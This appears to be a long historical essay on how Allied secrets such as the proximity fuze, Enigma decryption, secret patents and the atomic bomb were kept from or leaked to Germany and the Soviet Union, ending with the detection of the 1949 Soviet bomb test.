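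The Soviet Union got a fuze by another route. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer whose circle also passed on atomic secrets, stole a working one while employed by a defence contractor. His Soviet contact, Alexander Feklisov, later dated the handover to Christmas 1944. Two of Rosenberg's associates, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, specialised in radar. An article in a CIA journal, drawing on Feklisov's memoir and decoded Soviet cables, lists what they supplied, including Barr's plans for the SCR-584 radar and the M-9 gun director. With these plans and the stolen fuze, Soviet intelligence had all three parts of the system that American gunners used against the V-1, in which the radar tracked the target, the director aimed the gun and the proximity fuze exploded the shell.

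The fuze therefore stayed secret from the Soviet Union for about three and a half years after the 1941 test, and from Germany until the end of the war. Restricting where it was fired could keep the enemy from recovering duds, but could not stop an engineer from carrying a fuze out of a factory.

### The reading of Enigma

Britain had to hide its ability to read German Enigma messages rather than a device, because the Germans already had the cipher machine.

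Each time an operator pressed a key, at least one of Enigma's three wheels turned, so the path through the wiring changed with each letter. A current then passed through all three wheels and replaced the letter with another. A plugboard also swapped pairs of letters. The German army's version used three wheels out of five, which allowed 60 arrangements. The wheels had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and operators could connect the ten plugboard cables in about 1.5 × 10^14 ways. Together, these gave about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, and the Germans normally changed the settings every day.

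Nobody could try every Enigma setting, but codebreakers did not have to. Enigma never turned a letter into itself. Suppose a codebreaker guesses that a message contains a particular 20-letter phrase, such as the standard opening of a weather report, and slides the phrase along the cipher text. Each wrong position has a chance of 1 − (25/26)^20, or about 54 per cent, of lining up some letter with itself, which rules that position out. With a correct match, machines at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, could test the million or so arrangements and positions of the wheels without trying every plugboard connection.

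German investigators examined Enigma's security many times, and all the internal inquiries described in R.A. Ratcliff's history *Delusions of Intelligence* certified the ciphers as secure. This was partly because the investigators never tested the machine on real radio traffic, as Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a footnoted blog article, points out. They used artificial conditions and concentrated on reassuring statistics, but the weaknesses lay largely in what tired operators sent every day, such as stock phrases and predictable settings.

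German codebreakers might have realized that their own cipher machines could be broken if they had broken similar ones themselves. But they believed that advanced Allied machines such as the American Sigaba were unbreakable and put little effort into them, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book. The review also describes a vicious circle in which intelligence departments with few resources produced poor results and so lost standing. The Allies helped to maintain German confidence in the machines by providing other explanations for German losses. For example, before attacking a convoy they had located from decrypts, they often sent an aircraft that the convoy would see. *Napoleon vs Wellington* argues that such precautions mattered but were not the only reason the secret held.

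The Soviet Union found out about the codebreaking at Bletchley Park. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, worked there in 1942 and 1943 and passed on decrypts. The leak did not reach Germany, because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany and found the decrypts useful. Britain also gave Moscow some of the intelligence officially without revealing its source, which the Soviets agreed to protect.

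The British government did not admit the extent of the codebreaking until 1974, although close to ten thousand people had worked at Bletchley Park at its peak. The secret lasted much longer than expected under the FAS manual's rule that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Most of the staff had seen only a fragment of the work, and all of them had signed the Official Secrets Act. Codebreaking also left no weapon on a battlefield to make outsiders curious. The government had reason to keep insisting on silence after the war, because other countries still used rotor machines and secret work on ciphers continued.

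### Eleven thousand secret patents

Famous secrets may not be typical. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied thousands of ordinary ones. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Applicants who disobeyed could face two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. At their peak, the orders covered more than half of the radar and cryptography applications that later became patents.

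Officials could lift a secrecy order early if they learned that the enemy had comparable technology, but they rarely lifted one. One agency's records list 4,837 orders and note only 311 as lifted. An official admitted to a "natural tendency" to play safe. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945.

That shared end date let Gross measure how secrecy affected later invention, which he tracked through citations, the references that later patents make to earlier ones. Secrecy delayed the average secret patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but one filed in 1945 by almost nothing. Gross therefore compared secret patents with open ones of the same technical class and filing year, and looked at how the difference in citations changed between early and late filings. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would have been misleading, because officials chose the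 more important inventions for secrecy.

Among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the change in open patents. Gross found no effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original. Later patents cited both groups about equally, so secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a time, but not permanently.

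Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were also less likely to patent in the same field after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with almost none of those from secret patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

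To find out whether the inventions stayed out of public view, Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly a hundred of them in secret patents. He counted how often they occurred in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents followed the same trend as the use of the others. In 1945 it jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade.

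This is good evidence that the orders, together with ordinary military classification, kept the inventions out of print, but much weaker evidence that they kept rivals from getting them, because intelligence services do not publish what they steal. Barr and Sarant were handing over radar designs while Gross's word counts still showed no leak. The study also has gaps in its data. The Patent Office printed no citations before February 1947, and Gross could identify only about three quarters of the orders. He also could not establish how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

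### Exposure and attention

| Secret | Counted from | Rival | When the rival had it | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-power magnetron | February 1940 | Germany | February 1943 | 3 years |
| Foil strips | Early in the war | Germany | January 1942 at the latest | Little or none |
| Proximity fuze | May 1941 | Soviet Union | About December 1944 | 3½ years |
| Proximity fuze | May 1941 | Germany | Not before surrender | At least 4 years |
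| Reading of Enigma | Early 1940 | Soviet Union | 1942 | About 2 years |
| Reading of Enigma | Early 1940 | Germany | Not before surrender | At least 5 years |

The Allies kept secrets from Germany longest when they could use them without giving the Germans anything to examine. The magnetron stayed secret for only days once bombers carried it over enemy territory. Codebreaking exposed only a run of Allied successes, which the Germans could explain in other ways.

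Exposing a secret mattered only if someone recognised it. German soldiers stood among thousands of proximity fuzes without learning anything, and Telefunken knew the principle of the magnetron for years before anyone in authority took an interest. The Enigma investigators looked for the wrong thing, counting the machine's possible settings instead of trying to break real messages. These secrets held so long against Germany partly because of German inattention, which Allied security officers could encourage but not guarantee.

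The Soviet Union was more attentive, and it had agents inside British and American institutions. It got the secrets of the fuze and Enigma from people who worked with them, so Allied precautions on the battlefield could not protect either secret.

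## What Soviet spies passed on from the bomb projects, 1941–1945

The best evidence of what Soviet spies took from the atomic bomb projects comes from Soviet intelligence files. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from them by hand between 1993 and 1996. *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files* reproduces dated cables, couriers' reports and memoranda. The dates often let readers work out how long a piece of information took to reach Moscow. Two rival services did the spying. One was the GRU, the army's intelligence branch, and the other was the state security service, which changed its name several times and is best known as the KGB.

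Soviet officials did not always tell their superiors the truth, and Boris Merkulov, who ran the KGB, probably made a false claim about Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944), he told Beria, Stalin's police chief, that Oppenheimer had informed the Soviets in 1942 that the American work had begun, and had helped several of their sources gain access to it. Two months later, however, KGB headquarters told its New York station that it knew only that Oppenheimer oversaw the work at Los Alamos. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian says Oppenheimer rejected every recorded Soviet approach.

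### The British sources

In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, reported that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy since the 1930s, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who chaired the body supervising this work. He saw the reports that came to Hankey's office. A summary reached Moscow in September, about two months after the committee finished. Historians have disputed whether Cairncross or another British official, Donald Maclean, supplied it. But a KGB review of August 1945 credits Cairncross with supplying secret documents that arrived by the end of 1941 and became the starting point for organising the Soviet project.

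Britain also sent the MAUD report to the United States, where it had less effect at first. Ord recounts that Lyman Briggs, who headed the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. They learned of it only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British project, flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled the Nazis, joined the British project at Birmingham in mid-1941. By the GRU's account, it recruited him that August, although Fuchs later dated his first contact to early 1942. The GRU passed his calculations to Soviet officials twice in September 1941, then not again until May 1943. A break in contact partly explains the gap. His Soviet handler went home in July 1942, and a new one had taken over by October.

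For the next two years the KGB learned more about the American project in England than in America. Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist, worked in Cambridge with Hans Halban, a former member of Joliot-Curie's group. Their laboratory received secret American reports under an exchange agreement. Broda met a Soviet officer at an Underground station in January 1943 and agreed to report regularly. In March 1944 he supplied an American design for an experimental reactor. That summer a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library where the reports were kept. Soviet officers had the key copied, and Broda passed them all the latest American reports.

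Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association in London, gave the Soviets another 35 or more reports on uranium that she had taken from her office by June 1945. Because the United States shared work with Britain, American secrets were kept in buildings that American security officers did not control. In a plan from November 1944, the KGB complained that most of its information about the United States came from London.

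### The American and Canadian sites

Russell McNutt, a Communist civil engineer, worked in New York for Kellex, the company designing a huge plant at Oak Ridge. The plant separated uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which the slightly lighter molecules of a uranium gas pass through porous barriers a little faster than the rest. Julius Rosenberg, who also supplied the proximity fuze to the Soviets, had urged McNutt to apply for the job. McNutt provided a blueprint of one section in February 1944 and a plan of the equipment in one building, with four pages of drawings, in May 1945. Between those dates he worked some of the time on routine calculations for water and ventilation.

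The KGB wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge and offered to supplement his pay, but he refused. The move would have raised his wages from 75 to 80 dollars a week, and he had put 20,000 dollars into a summer hotel near New York.

Fuchs came to New York with a British mission in late 1943 to work on gaseous diffusion. In February 1944 he began meeting Harry Gold, an American chemist who acted as a KGB courier, and in March he handed over 50 pages. That summer Gold missed one meeting and Fuchs missed another, and in August Fuchs moved to Los Alamos without the KGB knowing where he had gone. Gold did not see him again until 21 February 1945, at the home of Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts. By then Fuchs was working on implosion, and he gave Gold notes that day. In early June, in Santa Fe, he handed over a large set of papers that included the bomb's design. On 19 September he gave Gold a further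 set that Gold thought covered everything.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered information to the Soviet Union while on leave in New York in October 1944. He did not know how to contact Soviet intelligence, so he asked at a company that distributed Soviet films. Its director sent him to Sergey Kurnakov, a journalist on a Russian-language newspaper, who took a written report and a list of the leading scientists.

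Kurnakov also wrote down what Hall had told him, working from memory because his wife had removed the report in case of a raid. His note put the bomb's force at 20 to 50 times that of an ordinary bomb of the same two-ton weight, or about a hundred tons at most. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons. The mistake may have been Hall's or Kurnakov's, but it shows that information passed on by word of mouth could be badly wrong.

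In the spring of 1945 Hall's friend Saville Sax travelled to New Mexico for more notes. Sax copied them in milk onto a newspaper and burned the originals. The Soviet officer in New York who developed the writing could not read every word but rated the material very valuable. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a cable of 26 May 1945 reported Hall's information on several methods of separating uranium isotopes.

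David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, was the brother of Rosenberg's wife, Ethel. Rosenberg recruited him in November 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who also told her husband that he was working on a bomb. His KGB file lists a plan of the site with sketches of buildings, 33 pages on the uranium bomb, and a 22-page description of an atomic bomb. He also supplied part of a triggering mechanism. Gold collected papers from him in Albuquerque in June 1945, on the same trip as his meeting with Fuchs, and Greenglass sent more through Rosenberg in September. The KGB later decided that Greenglass had too little education to be of much interest as an independent source, but in 1945 his information was a useful check on what Fuchs and Hall supplied.

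Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian reactor project, worked for the GRU. He gave it information about the reactor and, in the summer of 1945, 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The sample could help chemists with measurements but was far too small to be a source of bomb material. The Hiroshima bomb contained roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235, about 300 million times as much.

Much less is known about two other spies. George Koval, born in the United States to Communist parents, earned an engineering degree in Moscow before the GRU sent him back as a spy. The US Army drafted him and by chance assigned him to the bomb project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio, and was an active GRU source until his discharge in 1946. Oscar Seborer was an army technician at Los Alamos. No public document shows what Seborer handed over or when, and little is known about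 when Koval sent his reports.

### How quickly the implosion design reached Moscow

Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, proposed implosion in April 1943. In the summer of 1944 his colleagues found that a gun-type bomb would not work with reactor plutonium, and the laboratory reorganised around implosion. It settled on the design at the end of February 1945. On 13 June the KGB's New York station cabled Moscow technical details of the bomb's structure, which had come from Hall, and said a test would take place in July.

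| Event in the West | Date | Information reaches Moscow | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD committee completes its report | July 1941 | September 1941, in summary | About 2 months |
| Neddermeyer proposes implosion | April 1943 | By 16 March 1945 | At most 23 months |
| Los Alamos settles the plutonium bomb's design | End of February 1945 | 13 June 1945, in outline | About 3½ months |
| First atomic test | 16 July 1945 | No agent's report by 7 August | More than 3 weeks |

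The second arrival date comes from an assessment by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project. On 16 March 1945 he described implosion as a possibility that Soviet scientists had not considered. The principle of implosion had stayed secret for nearly two years, mainly because the KGB had no source at Los Alamos until Hall volunteered. The design stayed secret for a few months because by then Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all reporting. An outline of the bomb reached Moscow 33 days before the Americans tested one. The full papers took longer because they travelled by courier.

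The same network was poor at delivering news. Its sources in New Mexico could meet a courier only every few months, and a meeting with Hall planned for July was delayed until 18 August. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, headquarters was still asking New York whether the July test had taken place. Soviet intelligence learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American press conference.

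### How Kurchatov used the papers

The Soviet project was tiny when Kurchatov first saw the stolen material. Ord puts it at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352* (1943), a Soviet progress report from that February, records that an installation for separating uranium-235 was due by 1 January but existed only as a draft.

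In March 1943 Kurchatov read the British papers and reported to Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister overseeing the work. In his memorandum of 7 March, he wrote that the papers would let Soviet scientists skip many laborious stages, and he recommended two changes of direction. Soviet physicists had expected to separate uranium with centrifuges, but the British preferred gaseous diffusion, so Kurchatov added it to the Soviet plan. He also reconsidered a natural-uranium reactor, because British experiments suggested that one using heavy water would work.

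A second memorandum, on 22 March, dealt with plutonium. Kurchatov had found scattered remarks in the papers suggesting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for a bomb. He went back to the neglected Berkeley letter and other American papers, and listed the laboratories he wanted Soviet intelligence to investigate. At this stage the papers were more useful for choosing research than for building anything.

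Kurchatov read the spies' early material alone, and later he and the KGB let a handful of other physicists see selected parts. To protect the sources, he usually gave colleagues the conclusions without saying where they came from.

This secrecy slowed the Soviet project too. A KGB plan from the autumn of 1945 notes that Kurchatov's laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of the service's material that had "barely been used to this day". Someone still had to organise the papers, translate them and remove any clues to their origin, so the scientists who needed the information might wait many months after it reached Moscow. The project was also short of support. In August 1943 the head of KGB foreign intelligence called the laboratory's progress entirely unsatisfactory, and in September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria pleading for more support and citing the "colossal development" of the work abroad.

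Soviet leaders also feared that the Americans might be planting false designs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the Soviet bomb project's leaders had reason to expect execution if their first test failed, and that receiving the implosion design from two spies reassured them. The KGB was already comparing spies' accounts before the first American test. On 4 July 1945, its New York station reported that those from Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass mostly overlapped.

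Fuchs and Hall approached Soviet intelligence separately, in different countries, and neither knew about the other. If Soviet officials had given each man a one-in-five chance of being a plant, and the two cases were independent, the chance that both were plants would have been one in 25. But the two men worked at the same laboratory, so a deception organised there might have fooled both. Soviet scientists could rule that out only by repeating the measurements, which they did.

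### What the papers could not carry

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a count by Haynes and two co-authors that spies sent the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project, enough for detailed drawings of machinery as well as general principles. But a specialist's papers may make little sense without the rest of the project. In March 1944 Gold told Fuchs that his first batch of papers was satisfactory but lacked an overall description of the process. Fuchs was annoyed, because he had already given the GRU such a description in England. The KGB, which had since taken over handling him, apparently did not have it readily available.

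Spies could fill some of the gaps in the papers by answering questions. In April 1942 Moscow sent New York a list of questions about separation methods, the bomb's casing and detonation, and protection from radioactivity. Gold brought Fuchs more questions in June 1945. But an answer could take months to arrive, and a written reply was a poor substitute for watching someone do the work.

Oppenheimer made a similar point that autumn at a breakfast with a US senator, according to a KGB informant who was there, saying that giving another country the secret of the bomb would also mean sending experts and helping it build the plants and equipment. In October 1945 Joseph Weinberg, a former student of Oppenheimer's, suggested to a KGB contact that it would be better to move the "brains" to Moscow than to send information. The Soviets eventually brought Koval and Seborer to the Soviet Union, but distrust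 limited how much use they made of the two men, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

### Why security failed

The bomb projects needed more good scientists than they could find among people with spotless political records. When Birmingham asked to employ Fuchs in 1941, MI5, the British security service, found no political activity in his file since his arrival in Britain. It let him join, and a year later he became a British subject. He later entered the American project as a member of an official British mission, so American security officers largely relied on the British to check him. The most damaging evidence was in Germany, in the Gestapo's "very complete" file on him. In February 1945 Fuchs asked Gold to have Soviet troops destroy the file when they reached Kiel and Berlin.

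Counter-intelligence worked better against people who met known Soviet officers or Communist officials. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting a GRU officer and told the army, which called him up and posted him to rural Canada. A hidden microphone in a Communist organiser's house picked up Weinberg offering help, and he lost his place on the project. In both cases the authorities stopped the leak quickly rather than wait for enough evidence to prosecute. They missed Fuchs, who had been recruited abroad, and Greenglass, whose contacts were relatives. They also missed Hall, although his friend Sax had walked into the Soviet consulate with a copy of Hall's report.

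Divided responsibilities made American surveillance less effective. In 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, the FBI and army counter-intelligence followed the same Berkeley chemist to lunch with a Soviet officer. Neither had told the other, and the two teams met in the restaurant doorway. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding scrutiny from American politicians than about preventing espionage. Soviet intelligence was no better coordinated. The KGB spent years trying to recruit Hiskey without knowing that he already worked for the GRU.

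Most of the important spies acted from conviction. Fuchs turned down 1,000 dollars in February 1945, and Broda was offended when a Soviet officer gave him more than his expenses. Hall told Kurnakov that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with the atomic bomb, and that knowing about it would protect the Soviets from blackmail at a peace conference. These men were not spying for money, so security officers could not have caught them by looking for debts or unexplained spending. Greenglass accepted money, but he too said he thought the Soviet Union, as an ally, should have the information.

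Sympathy for the Soviet Union also made colleagues less likely to report a suspicion. According to a cable from New York, Hall's roommate at Los Alamos said in early 1945 that he would tell the Soviets about the project if he could. Hall hinted that he had already done something similar. The roommate got scared and moved out two weeks later, but Hall was confident that the roommate would not inform on him.

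### How the spies were exposed

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September 1945 with documents that exposed Nunn May. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the KGB, went to the FBI that autumn. Their defections disrupted Soviet espionage more than any wartime security measure had. On 27 October, after the FBI had detained another KGB agent, the KGB suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold. By August 1946 it did not know where Fuchs was. But the suspension came too late to protect the implosion design, which had left Los Alamos more than four months earlier.

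The other spies might have remained hidden without a mistake in Soviet ciphers. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each message into digits, then added random digits from a pad that they were supposed to use only once. Used correctly, this cipher is unbreakable. But some wartime pads contained duplicate pages, so the same random digits K sometimes concealed two messages, P₁ and P₂. The enciphered texts were

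C₁ = P₁ + K and C₂ = P₂ + K

Subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the random digits, giving C₁ − C₂ = P₁ − P₂. American codebreakers could then try likely words in one message and check whether they produced readable text in the other. This project, later called Venona, took years and recovered only a small part of the traffic.

The decrypts gave only cover names, so investigators had to match each spy's movements with personnel records. In late August 1949 the FBI told MI5 that someone connected with the British mission had leaked information during the war. By December MI5 was satisfied that only Fuchs fitted. It had no evidence it could use in court without revealing the codebreaking, and Fuchs denied everything in two interviews that month. He confessed in January 1950, eight years after his first delivery and more than four years after he handed over the plutonium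 bomb's design. By then he had also given the Soviets material on the hydrogen bomb.

After his arrest, Fuchs identified Gold from a film. Gold led investigators to Greenglass, whom they arrested in June 1950, and Greenglass led them to Rosenberg. Venona had also pointed to Hall, but he did not confess and the government never charged him. McNutt's role became public only in 2009, when historians published their study of Vassiliev's notebooks. Seborer's role did not become public until 2019.

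## From Hiroshima to the Soviet test, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years. For nearly all of that time, few people in Washington knew how much Soviet spies had taken, because Fuchs did not confess until January 1950. Anyone trying to predict when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb therefore had to judge what it could do by itself.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

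One of the earliest forecasts came from a committee of seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German-born physicist James Franck and including Szilard. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned the government that a nuclear arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It said other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

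The committee argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever the Americans concealed. It also expected secrecy to become harder in peacetime, when the project's scientists scattered to universities. Nor did it think the United States could corner the world's uranium, because a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was very likely to have large deposits. But it opposed an early atomic attack on Japan, partly so that rivals would enter the arms race reluctantly, without definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

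In 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe gave a similar forecast in *One World or None*, a book of essays on the bomb. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, they thought almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything, because there was no essential secret.

General Groves expected the Soviets to take 20 years to build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks, and President Truman thought they would never build one. Groves said publicly in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. When someone told him that nearly all the project's scientists disagreed, he replied that they did not understand the difficulty, which lay in engineering rather than science.

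The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took over the job of estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its estimates from October 1946, when its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they grew more confident but less accurate. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as "remotely possible". The analysts repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

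| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first use | Upper figure less than a month too early |
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
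| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

Franck's committee was a little lucky, because its forecast assumed a country working without stolen designs, and the Soviet Union had them. If spying saved the Soviets a year or two, they would have built a bomb without it in 1950 or 1951, and Seitz and Bethe's forecast would have been the closest.

All of these scientists had asked what any large country with good physicists could do once it knew the bomb worked. Groves relied on American industrial skill alone, which he assumed nobody could match soon. The CIA expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back, because the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore and the analysts' prewar geological surveys showed little on Soviet territory. British intelligence made the same assumption and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

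### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The CIA had evidence that the Soviets had more uranium than the agency believed. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day. By January the factory was sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while total American output was three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nothing outside nuclear work needed so much of it. In mid-1947 a source at the factory supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for Elektrostal, a uranium plant near Moscow.

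That much calcium could have produced 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the figures pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They rejected this reading because they had estimated Soviet reserves at 2,200 tons of uranium, too little to supply both reactors. They could have used the calcium figures to correct that estimate, but they trusted the geology more than the spy's report.

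The American timetable was a good guide to Soviet progress, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The Americans took 31 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. In their June 1947 paper, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best just got a small reactor running, added what appears to be the same 31 months, and arrived at January 1950 as the earliest conceivable date for a Soviet test. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and counting from then gives July 1949, a month before the actual test. The analysts used the right method with a starting date five months too late, but they presented the result as a worst case and moved their best guess to 1953.

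The CIA was also focused on the wrong kind of reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the agency knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but Soviet security kept it from learning that they had chosen to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor.

### Stalin's order of August 1945

When the war in Europe ended, the Soviet project was still small. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, and in the spring of 1945 nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists were in Germany looking for equipment, uranium and people. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, infers that work in Moscow almost stopped for two months. The Soviets brought back German physicists, some willing and some not, who spent the summer at country houses near Moscow.

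On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet atomic project top priority and put it under a special committee chaired by Beria. In January 1946, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II*, he told Kurchatov not to bother with small-scale work and to proceed "on a Russian scale". Thousands of pages of stolen papers had not persuaded Stalin to make this commitment, but the public use of the bomb did, much as Franck's committee had feared.

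*Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996) draws on a reunion of veterans near Moscow to describe how the Soviet bomb project worked in these years. Leaders set deadlines to match Stalin's birthday or other anniversaries, whether or not the data would be ready. Prisoners dug the foundations of the plants, and those whose sentences ended while they were at the plutonium works had them extended so that they could not talk about it.

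### Where the uranium came from

The Soviets needed uranium before anything else. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, which contained roughly six tons of metal. The first experimental reactor would need 46 tons and the first production reactor 150.

The rest of the uranium was in Germany. One Soviet team found nearly 100 tons of uranium oxide at a bombed factory in Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, searched for more. Records at a former paint factory in Berlin, where people had experimented with uranium, named a company that had shipped several hundred tons. Soviet counter-intelligence interrogated one of the company's managers and learned that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name. Khariton and Kikoin visited them all, and in the last they found more than 100 tons in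 the warehouse of a leather tannery.

In 1946 Kurchatov put the total amount of seized German uranium at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. If all of it had been oxide, it would have contained about 250 tons of metal, enough to fill both reactors. Veterans at a reunion told Reed and Kramish it was only 45 tonnes, but Kurchatov was writing within a year of the seizure. Khariton later reported that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year.

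The captured German specialists also helped. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production in Germany, did the same at Elektrostal. A declassified CIA study judged that the Germans there probably brought Soviet production of uranium metal forward by 6 to 12 months in 1946. This gain overlapped with the year Kurchatov said the ore had saved, since the ore was useless without the metalworking, so the two cannot simply be added.

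Meanwhile the Soviets sent more than 250 teams to survey their own territory for radioactivity. Mining employed 63,000 people, and in some places horses hauled the ore. The surveys eventually found 50 deposits containing 84,000 tonnes, nearly forty times the reserves given in the CIA's 1947 paper. Much of the ore was poor, containing only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. The Western hold on rich ore therefore made Soviet uranium production slower and more expensive, but could not stop it.

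### Reactors and plutonium

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 1946 | First chain reaction, in an experimental reactor in Moscow |
| 10 June 1948 | Production reactor starts in the Urals |
| 22 December 1948 | First irradiated fuel reaches the chemical plant |
| End of March 1949 | First metallic plutonium, 8.7 grams |
| End of June 1949 | Enough plutonium for a bomb |
| 18 August 1949 | Assembly tests begin |
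| 29 August 1949 | Test in Kazakhstan |

The production reactor contained 365 tonnes of graphite with an absorption of four millibarns, well below the limit that had worried the Germans in 1940. Its designers also left a margin for reactor poisoning, because intelligence sources had warned Kurchatov about it.

Stolen papers were less help in the chemical plant, where workers dissolved the fuel and extracted the plutonium. Scientists in Leningrad had designed a process that they expected to purify the plutonium a millionfold. It purified the plutonium only 860-fold, and the chemists had to develop a new process with ordinary laboratory equipment and no shielding. Liya Sokhina, who arrived at the plant in 1948 straight from university, recalled that only 40 per cent of the metal survived fabrication. Most of the plutonium went out with the waste or ended up as dust on the ceiling. Plutonium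 can ignite by itself in air, and the resulting explosions scattered its oxide throughout the building. Sokhina swept it from the rafters with a broom, without a mask or gloves. In 1949 more than 30 per cent of the workers in the plant received between 100 and 400 rads of radiation, compared with an American limit in the 1990s of 5 rads a year.

### The decision to copy

The Soviet designers resented using a stolen design and would have preferred to build their own bomb. But according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy of the American device. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Gordin's account that Stalin favored the American path because it would be the "fastest" and the "most reliable".

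Copying reduced the risk of a failed test. Whether it also saved time depends on what the designers would otherwise have done while they waited for plutonium. The copy yielded 22 kilotons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviets were slow to make more. In March 1949 Stalin authorised a factory meant to build 20 bombs a year, but the factory and its first three weapons were not finished until December 1951. Those weapons were copies of the 1949 bomb and already obsolete.

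### How the Americans found out

The Soviet government did not announce its test. It hoped to keep the bomb secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and it did not know that the Americans could detect explosions at a distance.

General Eisenhower had made the air force responsible for the system in September 1947, but an interim version was not running routinely until the spring of 1949. Burr (2009) edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He reports that on 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped dust from the air, and technicians found radioactivity on the filters. It was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. More flights collected more samples, the British sent up their own aircraft, and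 the navy examined rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington.

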